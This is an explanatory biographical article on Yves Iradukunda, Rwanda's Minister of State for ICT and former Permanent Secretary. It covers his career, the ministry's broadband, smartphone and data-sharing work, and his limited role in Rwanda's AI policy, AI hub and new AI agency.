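# Yves Iradukunda, Rwanda's Minister of State for ICT and former Permanent Secretary

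## Who is Yves Iradukunda, and how did he reach Rwanda's ICT ministry?

Yves Iradukunda has been Minister of State in Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) since 18 September 2025. For the five and a half years before that, he ran the ministry's administration as its Permanent Secretary. President Paul Kagame appointed him to both posts. He joined the government from a philanthropic organisation and had earlier worked for a design firm.

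President Paul Kagame first appointed Iradukunda to the ICT ministry as Permanent Secretary in a Cabinet reshuffle on 26 February 2020. He replaced Claudette Irere, who moved to the Ministry of Education as Minister of State for ICT and technical training. CGTN Africa's *Rwanda's Paul Kagame shakes up cabinet with changes to Health, Education ministries* called him "youthful". Most biographies date the appointment to March 2020, probably because he took over from Irere on 3 March, in front of the ministry's staff. "I can see the drive to serve our country to make a difference," he told them, according to MINICT's *PS Yves Iradukunda welcomed at the Ministry* (2020). Irere advised him to count on the team, since other sectors now depended on ICT to speed up the country's development.

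In September 2025, Kagame named Iradukunda Minister of State, a post that nobody had held at the ministry before. Eraste Rurangwa succeeded him as Permanent Secretary. Rurangwa came from the National Cyber Security Authority, where he had been acting head of the Data Protection Office. The same government statement announced new permanent secretaries at two other ministries and changes to several senior staff in the offices of the President and the Prime Minister, the Kigali newspaper The New Times reported.

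He took the oath on 6 October 2025, alongside the ministers of defence and of gender and family promotion, who had been abroad when the rest of the Cabinet was sworn in that July. Kagame told the three that technology, security and the family were foundations of the country's progress. He also warned that knowledge alone does not make a good office-holder and that people who repeat the same mistakes make their responsibilities meaningless. allAfrica's *Rwanda* presents these remarks as applying to office-holders in general and reports no explanation from Kagame for creating the new post or choosing Iradukunda.

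### The ministry and its three senior posts

MINICT makes and coordinates national policy on information technology, communications and innovation. MINICT's *About The Ministry* lists its aims as growing the economy, reducing poverty and empowering citizens. It has directors general for future planning, for innovation and emerging technologies, and for digital transformation.

Three officials rank above the directors general. The minister, Paula Ingabire, heads the ministry. The minister of state is a second minister who ranks below her, and the permanent secretary is the senior official who runs the administration under them. Government notices follow this order. *ITANGAZO RITURUTSE MU BIRO BYA MINISITIRI W’INTEBE*, an earlier announcement of appointments from Rwanda's Office of the Prime Minister, listed ministers first, then ministers of state, then permanent secretaries.

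In 2025, Iradukunda moved from permanent secretary, the ministry's top administrative post, to its political leadership as minister of state, serving under the same minister. Ministers of state sit in the Cabinet. When Kagame formed a new government in August 2024, allAfrica counted 21 ministers and nine ministers of state among its members.

Translation can hide the difference between the two posts, because both of Iradukunda's titles begin with the word for "secretary" in Kinyarwanda. A minister of state is an *Umunyamabanga wa Leta* ("secretary of state"), and a permanent secretary is an *Umunyamabanga Uhoraho*. French-language reports also use "secrétaire d'État" for a minister of state. RNA News' *Uwacu Julienne a été nommée Ministre de la Fonction Publique* (2026), for example, uses it for a former minister of state at the youth and culture ministry.

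Some ministers of state have a defined field. Irere was responsible for ICT and technical training at the Ministry of Education, and another minister of state was responsible for social affairs at the Ministry of Local Government. Iradukunda's title has no such limit, and MINICT's profiles of him and Ingabire do not show how they divide the work.

### Two common errors about his title

In the week of the 2025 appointment, Njoya (2025) wrongly reported in *Rwanda Names Tech Policy Veteran Yves Iradukunda as New Minister of ICT* that he had succeeded Ingabire, "who previously served as the full minister". Iradukunda's post was new and Ingabire kept hers; MINICT lists the two side by side. More than a year later, on 21 October 2026, Ingabire was still speaking as Minister of ICT and Innovation when she urged young people to use social media to acquire digital skills, at a public meeting with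 Kagame that drew 10,000 people to the BK Arena, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The error affects more than the headline. Njoya also wrote that the new minister's mandate was to narrow the digital divide between town and country, help startups grow, strengthen cybersecurity and develop young people's skills. That reads like the agenda of the whole ministry, and Njoya cites no document that assigns it to Iradukunda, so it is safer to treat the list as a description of MINICT's work than as his own brief.

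The other mistake is an outdated title. eLearning Africa's *Yves Iradukunda*, a speaker profile for a conference in Togo in May 2027, still lists him as Permanent Secretary. The sessions beside his name took place in 2024, so the organisers have evidently reused an old profile. Two of his former employers, MASS Design Group and Bridge2Rwanda, also still use the earlier title. MWC Kigali's *Yves Iradukunda*, a 2025 page from the organisers of a Kigali technology conference, correctly lists him as Minister of State. He spoke and signed documents as Permanent Secretary before 18 September 2025, and has done so as Minister of State since then.

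He still held that post in early December 2026. The last large round of appointments before then, at the end of October, included a new minister of public service and labour, new ambassadors and a new head of the company Irembo. RNA News reported no change at the top of MINICT in that round, and press coverage in November and early December reported none after it.

### From Oklahoma to Kigali

Iradukunda's first degree was a bachelor's in mathematics and computer science from Oklahoma Christian University, a private university in the United States. He attended as a Presidential Scholar, according to Bridge2Rwanda's *Yves Iradukunda*. The programme is a Rwandan state scholarship for high-achieving students. His published biographies give no date for the degree, or for almost anything else before 2020.

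His career began at Bridge2Rwanda, a nonprofit that helps young Rwandans get into universities abroad and then find work. As a career advisor there, he coached and mentored scholars and young professionals and helped to place them in jobs. He stayed involved with the organisation after leaving that job. At some point after he joined the ministry, Bridge2Rwanda wrote that he had worked closely with it for almost ten years, which would put the start at around 2010 or a few years later. In August 2020, five months after he became Permanent Secretary, it announced his unanimous election to its board of directors in *Yves Iradukunda Elected as the Newest Member of B2R's Board of Directors* (2020). Its biography of him instead mentions a past seat on a board of advisors. He may have held both seats, or Bridge2Rwanda may have used two names for the same one.

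He also co-founded Emerging Leaders and Entrepreneurs of Rwanda, which promotes leadership and entrepreneurship, and became its chief executive. Bridge2Rwanda describes him as still holding that position while Permanent Secretary, but Njoya calls him its former leader. Neither gives a date for its founding or his departure. MINICT does not name the organisation in his official biography and writes only that, during his time at Bridge2Rwanda, he "helped launch and manage a startup and other youth-focused initiatives", which probably include it.

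The best-documented part of his early career is his time at MASS Design Group, a design firm with offices in Kigali and the United States. He joined as operations manager for East Africa and became senior director of operations within three years, according to an interview published by the African Leadership University School of Business (ALUSB) as he neared the end of his MBA there. The interview lists him in the class of 2019, so he probably joined MASS in about 2016. When interviewed, he was spending most of his time bringing in new staff, starting new projects and managing relations with the firm's partners.

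Sources differ on his title and responsibilities at MASS Design Group. MINICT and the firm both call him a "Senior Director", while Bridge2Rwanda calls him global director of operations and Njoya gives a similar title. According to the firm's *Yves Iradukunda*, he oversaw operations in Rwanda and ensured coordination with its other offices. According to MINICT's official biography, he "oversaw operations across international offices" and also coordinated design and construction projects. The firm's account is narrower, and the firm is best placed to know. Its account also fits the title of senior director, which ALUSB used while he was still in the job. The broader account has spread further because MWC Kigali reprints MINICT's text. The duties hardly conflict, since a director who runs the Kigali office and coordinates with the others could fairly describe his work either way.

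He took the MBA while working at MASS. The course was mainly remote, with short periods of intensive in-person teaching, and he told the school that he used weekends to catch up after a hectic week. He enrolled to get general management training and to learn more about entrepreneurship and leadership in particular. He hoped the degree would let him "understand my previous experiences through different lenses" and teach him what it meant to inspire colleagues and the wider society. He chose this school for its focus on Africa, where he saw many untapped opportunities, and for its network of professionals working in different African markets.

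ALUSB published the interview to attract applicants, which may have influenced its praise for the course. The reasons he gives are still useful because they are among his few statements about his career from before he held public office. He talks about enterprise, African markets and managing people, which all matched his work at the time, but he does not mention technology.

He left MASS to become country director for Rwanda at Allan & Gill Gray Philanthropy, a charity named after the South African investor Allan Gray and his wife. He must have been there for little more than a year at most before he left for the ministry, because he was still at MASS when he spoke to the business school, shortly before he graduated with the class of 2019, and the reshuffle came in February 2020. His biographers give only his title, so the size of the Rwandan office, the projects it paid for and his part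 in choosing them remain unknown.

MASS credits him with a diploma in public service innovation from the University of Cambridge's Judge Business School. The subject would suit someone already in government, but no biography gives a date for the diploma, and MINICT's official one omits it. The diploma was mentioned by June 2024, when he used the MASS text as his profile for a business event in Berlin (b2match, *Rwanda Tech & BPO Summit 2024*).

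His route to the ministry was unusual compared with those of his colleagues there. Ingabire studied computer engineering, led ICT business development at the Rwanda Development Board and coordinated Smart Africa, an initiative to spread broadband across the continent. Rurangwa wrote software for a company in Tokyo and later worked as a developer and project manager at WiredIn Rwanda before moving into cybersecurity and data protection. Iradukunda had a computer science degree, but his jobs were in career advice, operations and philanthropy, and no source found so far shows that he worked at a technology company. The startup in his official biography may have been one, but MINICT gives neither its name nor its business.

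This background is relevant to the job of permanent secretary, which consists largely of running an organisation. Iradukunda had spent several years recruiting staff, starting projects and working with partners across borders. Kagame may have chosen him for that experience, but neither CGTN Africa nor MINICT reported a reason in 2020.

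## What did he do as Permanent Secretary from 2020 to 2025?

As Permanent Secretary, Iradukunda managed MINICT's budget, staff and contracts. During his term the ministry ended a monopoly on 4G networks, tried several ways of getting smartphones to people who could not afford them, and wrote common rules for sharing government data. His own part in these projects is hard to determine, because the minister and her directors general often presented the projects in public.

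### The duties of the office

A permanent secretary in Rwanda is the ministry's chief budget manager. Under the public finance rules in force when Iradukunda took office, he had to prepare the ministry's annual plan and budget, control its spending, keep its accounts and report to the finance ministry. He also had to act on auditors' recommendations and make sure bodies under his responsibility used public money properly. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, could call him in to explain how the ministry had used its budget.

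The finance ministry reminded officials of these duties at a three-day workshop in November 2023, according to MINECOFIN's *Chief Budget Managers called to pursue excellence in discharging their duties* (2023). Richard Tusabe, the minister of state for the national treasury, told chief budget managers from across government to stop practices that gave poor value for money.

The job goes well beyond accounts. *Strategic Advisor to the Permanent Secretary* (2020), a Ministry of Education vacancy notice published by Great Rwanda Jobs, describes the permanent secretary's office as the ministry's "heart and centre". The office followed the work of every department and affiliated agency, enforced contracts and agreements, and dealt with donors and NGOs. Though written for another ministry, the notice is a fair guide to what the same post involved at MINICT.

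His office at MINICT had six staff: two legal specialists, a personnel specialist, a procurement officer, a communications officer and an assistant. The organisation chart in *Prime Minister's Order No 083/03 of 14/08/2020* (Official Gazette, Rwanda, 2020) places four public bodies beside this office, including the agency responsible for government IT (RISA), the national identification agency (NIDA) and the post office. It places the telecoms regulator, RURA, beside the minister's office. The chart does not explain these positions, but they suggest that Iradukunda dealt more with the agencies that deliver digital services than with the regulator.

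The August 2020 order also gave the ministry 49 posts, up from 35 under the 2017 structure. The additions included specialists in emerging technologies and data protection, and a data scientist. Iradukunda cannot take much credit for the expansion, since he had been in office for only five months and the Minister of Public Service and Labour proposed the order, but he had to manage the larger ministry.

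The older rules help explain how he could enter government at this level from a philanthropic organisation. *Prime Minister's Order No 113/03 of 08/11/2017* (Rwanda's Official Gazette, 2017), which still applied when Kagame appointed him, classed the minister and the permanent secretary as political appointees and set no degree or experience requirements for either post. It required particular degrees, and often years of experience, for lower-level jobs in the ministry.

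### The end of the 4G monopoly

eLearning Africa, in its conference profile of Iradukunda, calls him "instrumental in shaping the telecommunications policy of Rwanda". The biggest change in that field during his term came with MINICT's *The National Broadband Policy and Strategy* (2022), dated October 2022.

Until then, Rwanda had relied on a single wholesale 4G network. In 2013 the government gave a 25-year licence to Korea Telecom Rwanda Networks, a company it had set up with Korea Telecom. The company built the network and sold capacity on it to the mobile operators, which sold 4G service to the public. This model is appealing because a country pays for one set of masts instead of several, and can extend the network to places where competing companies might see no profit.

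In a 2021 submission to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, RURA (2021) put 4G coverage above 96%. But only 24% of the population used mobile internet of any kind at the end of 2021, while another 75% lived within range of a mobile broadband network but did not use it, according to GSMA's *Rwanda reverses decision to depend on a Single Wholesale Network*.

The 2022 policy opened 4G, 5G and later technologies to competing operators. Over the next two years, 4G penetration rose from 2% to 30%, according to *Abandoning its single wholesale network unlocks significant connectivity growth for Rwanda*, by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA. GSMA credits competition with the increase, but mobile operators stood to gain from the reform. Competition probably did matter a great deal, since penetration was so low after nine years of monopoly. But the operators and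 the government were also promoting cheap 4G phones in the same period, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from licensing alone.

Iradukunda probably worked on the broadband policy, since his ministry published it and he ran the staff responsible for developing such policies. That does not establish that he was "instrumental", and eLearning Africa names no decision that he shaped. Speakers or their employers usually supply conference biographies, so the praise may well have come from him or his ministry. His official MINICT biography lists his posts and degrees but does not credit him with any policy.

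### Smartphones and partnerships

eLearning Africa also credits him with "brokering innovative partnerships to expand digital inclusion and connectivity". The ministry certainly had such partnerships. The best documented is Connect Rwanda, a smartphone campaign with the phone company MTN Rwanda, but it began before he arrived.

MINICT and MTN launched the campaign on 21 December 2019, asking companies and individuals to pledge phones for people without one. They planned to collect at least one million phones in three months, according to the *Cabinet communiqué of 28.01.2020* from Rwanda's Office of the Prime Minister (2020). Iradukunda therefore took over in the campaign's last weeks, and the delivery of the phones fell within his term.

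The campaign fell far short of its target. Tech Africa News (2021) reported that by November 2021, donors had pledged just over 44,000 phones and handed over 24,973, of which 7,670 had reached their new owners. MTN Rwanda later put the final number of recipients at 26,599, less than 3% of the target. The pandemic, which reached Rwanda in the month Iradukunda became Permanent Secretary, must have made fundraising and distribution harder, but even the pledges amounted to less than 5% of the target.

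In the second phase, the ministry moved from donations to cheaper phones and credit. Ingabire had announced in 2021 that it would work with lenders and retailers on ways to help people buy phones. The need for affordable phones became more urgent once operators could build their own 4G networks. Two months after Airtel Rwanda received its 4G licence, its managing director, Emmanuel Hamez, estimated that only about a quarter of handsets in the country could use 4G. He argued in The New Times' *Airtel Rwanda unveils affordable 4G smartphones* that a strong network made no sense without phones to connect to it. Airtel worked with the government to sell a low-cost model, and by December 2023 it was offering buyers a gigabyte of data a day for 1,000 Rwandan francs a month, less than one US dollar.

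MTN followed in March 2024 with a cheap 4G phone of its own, the Ikosora+. The ministry's broadband targets by then were for 80% of individuals and 90% of households to have a smartphone, and for 80% of people to use broadband, according to InyaRwanda's *MTN Rwanda and Ministry of ICT Launch Connect Rwanda 2.0* (2024). (InyaRwanda dates the policy behind these targets to October 2023, a year too late.)

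Actual smartphone ownership was far lower. According to allAfrica, Gordon Kalema, then the ministry's director general for digital transformation, cited census results in December 2023 showing that fewer than 30% of households had a smartphone. TechCabal's *Rwanda hits 38% internet penetration, but cost still keeps millions offline* reports that the national household survey put the figure at 34% in 2024. The same survey found that 57% of people in towns used the internet, compared with 19% in the countryside.

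Credit seems to have worked better than donations. MTN has since reported selling more than 30,000 smartphones in two years through a financing scheme with the company Yellow, about half of them to people who had never owned one, according to allAfrica. The scheme has reached more people than the first phase of Connect Rwanda, though it too is small compared with the ministry's targets.

Esther Kunda, MINICT's director general for innovation and emerging technologies, acknowledged the gap in June 2025, while Iradukunda was still Permanent Secretary. She said that "infrastructure alone isn't inclusion" and named access and affordability, especially in rural areas, as the main remaining problems. In March 2026, after his term had ended, Ingabire met phone importers to discuss shutting down the 2G and 3G networks. A lack of smartphones and gaps in rural coverage were still among the main obstacles,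 according to We Are Tech Africa's *Rwanda plans 2G and 3G shutdown to accelerate broadband growth*.

Ingabire, Kalema and Kunda made the ministry's case in these reports, and none of the deals is clearly linked to Iradukunda personally. Permanent secretaries normally negotiate and enforce agreements with partners, so he may have done much of this work out of public view. The most direct evidence that he sought partners himself is a short message on his profile for the Berlin business summit of June 2024, in which he told other participants that he looked forward to "discussing GBS opportunities in Rwanda", according to b2match. GBS, or global business services, is the industry that handles customer support, accounting and similar work for foreign companies. The message was about bringing jobs to Rwanda, which is a different aim from getting more Rwandans online.

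He also took part in the 2024 eLearning Africa conference, where his sessions included one on 31 May about adding robotics and coding to school curricula. After his promotion, he spoke for Rwanda at the ITU's world development conference in Baku. Iradukunda (2025) called for a digital economy that "brings benefit to all of humanity" and told delegates that Rwanda's policies matched the conference's theme.

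### The EDISON Alliance

While Permanent Secretary, Iradukunda was a Board Deputy of the EDISON Alliance, according to eLearning Africa. The alliance is a network of governments, companies and other organisations that aimed to connect one billion people to essential digital services by 2025. The World Economic Forum, which started the alliance, announced in September 2024 that it had passed that number.

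The title suggests that he supported or stood in for a full member of the board. eLearning Africa does not name that member, say when he served or mention any project he worked on. The billion people include users of programmes in many countries, most of them unrelated to Rwanda. His seat is better evidence of the ministry's international contacts than of any result he achieved.

### His own account of results

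Iradukunda summarized the ministry's work in the foreword to MINICT's *#TechHubChronicles* (2025), a newsletter covering April to August 2025, his last months as Permanent Secretary. He wrote that Rwanda's digital transformation had "reached new heights", credited "dedication, teamwork, and a shared vision", and claimed no achievement for himself. He mentioned that April's AI summit in Kigali but wrote mostly about services and training for the public.

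The National Data Sharing Policy, which the government launched in May 2025, probably matters most for how the state works. It sets rules for exchanging data securely between public institutions. Without such an exchange, a citizen who needs a service may have to carry proof from one office to another. Under the policy, the second office should be able to check the information with the first. Officials can also combine data from several institutions when they plan transport or try to raise farm output.

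MINICT leads the work through a new Data Governance Unit and a shared platform, with 10 billion Rwandan francs (about $7 million) for common standards and safeguards. Before the policy, in Iradukunda's first year, the Cabinet had approved a draft data protection law, according to the *Statement on Cabinet Decisions of 27th October 2020* (2020) from Rwanda's Office of the Prime Minister.

Iradukunda wrote that the data policy "is transforming how government institutions exchange information". That was a bold claim for a policy a few months old. MINICT does not say how many institutions had joined the platform or how many services had become faster, and it was still encouraging institutions to take part.

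He also praised the digital ID early, describing its rollout as "connecting citizens to essential services". MINICT reports in the same newsletter that pre-enrolment began only on 7 August 2025. At that stage, people were checking their civil registration records before giving fingerprints and face and iris scans.

The Digital Ambassadors Program sends young people into communities to teach basic digital skills. It had 50 ambassadors in September 2017 and grew to more than 2,000. MINICT credits them with training more than 3.2 million people and helping to raise digital literacy from 10% in 2017 to more than 75% in 2024. In July 2025 the programme was a "Champion" in an international ITU awards scheme.

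The award is outside recognition of the programme, but the literacy figure is the ministry's own, and MINICT does not explain how it defines literacy. The figure is hard to reconcile with a survey in which only 19% of rural people used the internet, unless many of the people counted as literate rarely use the skills they learned. ICTD, the International Centre for Tax and Development, also lists digital literacy among Rwanda's continuing problems. It notes that the country's score in the UN e-government index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.58 in 2024. The index covers online services, telecoms infrastructure and education, so it is a broader measure than the ministry's count of people trained.

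Two of the other projects in his foreword were mainly meant to inform the public. MINICT launched the podcast Tech Decoded on 6 May 2025 to explain its policies in ordinary language. The first season had eight episodes, on subjects including drones, smart cities and the digital ID. The ministry has not said how many people listened.

KUSANYA, which began on 28 May 2025, encourages people to hand in old electronics for recycling at more than 20 collection points. MINICT estimates that Rwanda produces up to 15,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year. The ministry writes that the country has already recovered "thousands of tonnes", but it does not say over how many years, so the share it recycles is unclear.

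## What part has he played in Rwanda's AI policy, and what has he said about AI?

Iradukunda was running MINICT's administration when the Cabinet approved Rwanda's National AI Policy, and stayed in that job for more than two years afterwards. No source found so far names him as the policy's author. His reported statements on AI are few and mostly about projects, funding and skills. Ingabire speaks for the government about AI far more often.

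### The National AI Policy

The Cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. Its mission is to use AI for economic growth and a better quality of life, and to make Rwanda "a global innovator for responsible and inclusive AI". MINICT and RURA developed it with support from FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ; The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), which the government set up in Kigali with the World Economic Forum. MINICT's *The National AI Policy* reports more than 120 participants in eight workshops.

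The policy has six priority areas. The first three are skills, computing infrastructure and data, which are the foundations for the rest. The next two are the use of AI by the public sector and by private companies. The sixth is practical ethical guidelines, the only area that the ministry classes as a safeguard.

Under these headings MINICT made 14 recommendations, ranging from retraining workers and adapting school curricula to creating a presidential council on AI and a network of ethics officers across government. Moses Mugisha estimates that about 70% of the policy's substance concerns skills. In an allAfrica opinion piece, *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), he calls this a deliberate choice to help people understand AI before writing rules for it. Only four of the 14 recommendations are mainly about education and skills, so he is presumably also counting training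 the ministry planned under other headings.

Iradukunda most likely contributed to the policy by helping to carry it out. MINICT planned to open an internal Responsible AI Office in the policy's first year to coordinate the work and monitor progress. The ministry evidently created some version of it, because iAfrica reported in 2026 that a new agency was taking over from MINICT's "AI Office". If the office opened on schedule, Iradukunda was the official responsible for its budget and staff.

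Even then, much of the work took place outside his ministry. MINICT's *Artificial Intelligence Background* lists the policy among C4IR Rwanda's projects, along with an index of the country's AI readiness and a trial framework for using health chatbots responsibly.

### The Global AI Summit on Africa

His first known interviews about AI date from April 2025, when he was still Permanent Secretary and MINICT, C4IR Rwanda and the World Economic Forum held the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. CNBC Africa interviewed him on 2 April, the day before the summit opened. *Rwanda set to host global AI summit* (2025) includes the video and a machine-generated summary, which CNBC Africa warns may be inaccurate. The summary covers subjects such as talent, infrastructure and foreign partnerships, but only the recording is reliable evidence of what he said about them.

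During the summit he also recorded the first episode of Tech Decoded, the ministry's podcast. MINICT's *AI, Africa & Ambition* promises his "unfiltered insights" on policy, infrastructure, partnerships and local talent. That description is generous, since the ministry was interviewing its own top administrator, and the written summary includes none of his answers.

The summit drew more than 1,000 people and ended with an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which Crystal Rugege, C4IR Rwanda's managing director, presented. Its commitments included AI education across the continent, secure and open systems for sharing data, and affordable computing for researchers and companies. It also backed creating an Africa AI Council and set a goal of raising a $60 billion fund, The New Times reported. The declaration did not commit anyone to pay for the fund.

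At the summit on 3 April, Ingabire and Trevor Mundel, the Gates Foundation's president of global health, signed a smaller, funded agreement on the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. The hub, hosted by C4IR Rwanda, aims to bring AI tools into health, education and agriculture. It was the first of four that the foundation planned in Africa.

### The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub

On 16 October 2025, four weeks after he became Minister of State, Iradukunda told senators that funding for Rwanda's AI hub had risen to $17.5 million. The Gates Foundation had first committed $7.5 million over three years. "This is a project that will continue to grow," he said, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). Part of the money would go to local startups, and he expected the first tools to be in use in 2026.

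It is unclear who supplied the extra $10 million. The New Times credited the whole sum to the Gates Foundation, but allAfrica wrote in June 2026 that it came from "partners such as" the foundation.

The New Times described five main projects, two of which would give advice directly to the public. Irembo is developing a telemedicine service in which AI assesses a patient's symptoms, gives advice in Kinyarwanda and directs the patient to suitable care. Patients could reach it by voice call or through simple text menus that work on any mobile phone, which is important because most Rwandan households have no smartphone. A farming service would send smallholders advice on crops, pests, soil and prices by text message, WhatsApp or phone, or through local agents.

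One of the three projects is an ultrasound tool for pregnant women, and another is a marking tool for primary schools. The third would help Rwanda Medical Supply, which provides medicines to the health system, forecast demand and compare suppliers' prices so that clinics run out of medicines less often.

The ultrasound tool shows how AI might help where specialists are scarce. In an ordinary scan, a trained operator finds the right view of the fetus and measures it. With the AI tool, a nurse or midwife with minimal training makes a few simple sweeps of the probe over the woman's abdomen. From the images, the software estimates the size of the fetus and how far along the pregnancy is, and helps identify high-risk cases. Results take less than ten minutes, so the nurse could decide during the same visit whether the woman needs to go to a hospital.

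Staff need to know how far along a pregnancy is to interpret almost everything else. A fetus that is small at 36 weeks might be a normal size at 32, and a nurse who does not know the length of the pregnancy cannot easily tell whether labour has started too early. Even a correct warning helps only if the woman can get to a hospital that can treat her. The New Times gives no figures for the tool's accuracy.

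The marking tool is for English and mathematics in the first five grades. A teacher photographs pupils' answer sheets, and the software marks them, finds gaps in each pupil's knowledge and recommends what to work on. According to The New Times, Iradukunda argued that AI could narrow the gap between teachers and pupils by tailoring help to each child, especially in overcrowded classrooms.

The argument is reasonable but limited. A teacher with a very large class has little time to study every answer sheet, and automatic marking could quickly show which children are falling behind and in what. But the teacher must still find time to help them in a class that is just as large. The New Times supports the project by citing similar tools in India, which completed 6.23 million assessments in a year, but that figure does not measure whether pupils learned more.

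No results from the five projects have turned up so far. In June 2026, allAfrica still described the hub as supporting the development of such tools, so Iradukunda's forecast that the first would be running that year remains unconfirmed. A different health tool launched in February 2026. It listens during a consultation and helps the doctor or nurse decide on treatment, according to RadioTV10's *Key things to know about Rwanda's newly established National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). The tool is part of Horizon 1000, a partnership between Rwanda, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI that aims to reach 1,000 health facilities across Africa by 2028.

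### From Baku to the Kigali forum

In November 2025, Iradukunda spoke for Rwanda at the ITU's development conference in Baku, mostly about connectivity. He promised every Rwandan affordable broadband, access to a device and the skills to use it, and he welcomed new satellite services as a way to reach people without a connection. He also mentioned the digital ID.

In his main point about AI, he told delegates that the National Data Sharing Policy was helping public institutions and companies to innovate and opening up uses of AI in the economy and public services, according to the Government of Rwanda's text of the speech. This follows from the National AI Policy, in which MINICT had complained that little of the country's data was digital and most of it was inaccessible. He gave no example of an AI system that the data-sharing policy had made possible.

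He then quoted Kagame's warning that "Africa cannot afford to be left behind once again" and listed the Kigali summit and Rwanda's support for an Africa AI Council among the country's contributions. He ended by asking for votes to give Rwanda another term, from 2027 to 2030, on the ITU Council, the 48-member body that governs the agency between its main conferences.

ITU members re-elected Rwanda to the Council at their conference in Doha in November 2026, according to RNA News' *Rwanda re-elected to the ITU Council for 2027–2030* (2026). Africa has 13 seats on the Council, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania Re-Elected to Global Telecoms Governing Body* (2026), and Rwanda has held one continuously since 2010. Iradukunda announced the candidacy, but Rwanda was already in a strong position after 16 years on the Council, and RNA News does not mention him in its report.

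His next reported remarks on AI came at the AI for Impact Global South Forum in Kigali on 21 January 2026. Rwanda and India hosted it with Wadhwani AI Global, an Indian organisation that helps governments use AI in public services. The forum was a preparatory event for India's AI Impact Summit, where Rwanda was to co-chair the discussions on human capital. The New Times paraphrased Iradukunda as saying that Africa's success with AI depends on deliberate investment in people and on uses that directly benefit citizens.

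That was close to the hosts' shared message. Sunil Wadhwani, the organisation's founder, also told the forum that usefulness to citizens mattered more than how advanced AI becomes, and that governments should judge success by outcomes, not by pilot projects. Iradukunda's emphasis on people also matches the National AI Policy, which puts skills first.

In April 2026, UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* supported that emphasis, listing a small pool of advanced AI talent among the country's main constraints. But it also listed fragmented data, expensive computing and a lack of finance for ambitious technology companies, which training alone would not fix. His latest public remarks on AI found so far were at the January forum.

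### Risk, safety and regulation

Iradukunda has said very little in public about the risks of AI. In Baku he said rapid technological change was bringing "new opportunities and also challenges", but did not name the challenges. In his 2025 foreword to MINICT's newsletter, he praised "safe and responsible technology use", but he was referring to KUSANYA, the campaign to recycle old electronics.

No statement by him has been found on the misuse of AI, people losing control of it, the dangers of much more advanced systems, or how Rwanda should regulate it, so his views on these subjects are unknown. Most of his speaking engagements were about funding, connectivity or international cooperation, and newspapers reported only a sentence or two from some of them. The two recordings from April 2025 may contain more.

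In the National AI Policy, MINICT described AI's opportunities as "inextricably connected with risks" and called for precautions to keep AI systems from harming citizens. RURA wrote the accompanying ethical guidelines, which the government planned to update through a yearly public consultation. MINICT also wanted regulators to learn enough about AI to oversee it, which Mugisha considers the hardest part. One of the policy's five ethical principles is explicability, which in his view requires regulators to understand how an AI system works.

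As Permanent Secretary, Iradukunda was responsible for helping to carry out these plans. They are evidence of what his ministry intended, not of his personal opinions.

### How his statements compare with Ingabire's

Ingabire has been more specific about one danger, telling an East African science conference that "the greatest risk is remaining consumers of AI systems built elsewhere". According to Nkurunziza's *Africa Must Build Its Own AI, Says Rwanda's ICT Minister*, she said systems trained on foreign data could misdiagnose patients, misread markets and misclassify crops. She wanted partnerships with foreign organisations to rest on "equity, not dependency".

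Her warning applies to the projects that Iradukunda presented to the Senate. An ultrasound model trained on women elsewhere might perform worse in Rwanda, and a farming service might give poor advice if its developers had little data on local soils and crops. Developers can reduce these risks by training and testing their tools on Rwandan data. The hub also depends on foreign money, since the Gates Foundation provided at least the first $7.5 million.

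Iradukunda has not made this argument in any statement found so far. The line from Kagame that he quoted in Baku is about the fear of falling behind. The two concerns can conflict, because the quickest way to catch up is often to adopt a system that someone else has built. He and Ingabire do not necessarily disagree, since she too has argued for moving quickly. His successor as Permanent Secretary, Rurangwa, wrote in MINICT's *TechHub Chronicles* (2026) of "a sovereign AI ecosystem built by Africa and for Africa", which suggests that her view is common in the ministry.

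Ingabire also speaks for Rwanda on AI much more often than Iradukunda does. She announced a target for AI to contribute up to 6% of GDP (International Science Council, 2026). She addressed a World Bank event on a planned Digital and AI Compact, which she described as a shared roadmap for investment (ITWeb Africa, *Rwanda advances digital and AI agenda*). On 29 June 2026 she was in Cairo to discuss cooperation on AI with her Egyptian counterpart (allAfrica, *Rwanda, Egypt Move to Strengthen Ai, Digital Tech Partnership*, 2026).

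She also represented the country, as full ministers normally do, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to the Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland's *Rwanda Participates in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, WSIS Forum 2026* (2026), which calls her Paula Musoni. Iradukunda's known appearances since his promotion suggest that he reports on particular programmes and sometimes represents Rwanda abroad, while she sets out the overall policy.

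### The National AI Agency

The biggest recent change in Rwanda's AI policy came on 8 June 2026, when the Cabinet approved a National AI Agency, the country's first public institution devoted entirely to AI. Its work will include research, training, ethics and safety, support for industry, and bringing AI into government.

In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, Ingabire explained that the agency was being created because several institutions were doing useful work on AI but none had a mandate to lead it nationally. She wanted the agency to speed up projects and address shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment. C4IR Rwanda would continue to work on policy and the governance of new technologies, and the agency would focus on putting AI to use. The ministry would oversee the agency's creation.

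Kagame appointed three of its senior officials on 27 October 2026. Olivier Twagirayezu, who had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub since 2025, became chief operations officer. Jessica Ingabire, a former analyst in the President's office, became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships. allAfrica's report of the appointments named no chief executive.

No source found so far describes a role for Iradukunda in the agency. He may well be involved, since as Minister of State he sits in the Cabinet that approved it and helps lead the ministry that is setting it up. But it was Ingabire who argued for it publicly, and neither her interview nor the reports of the Cabinet decision and the appointments mention him.
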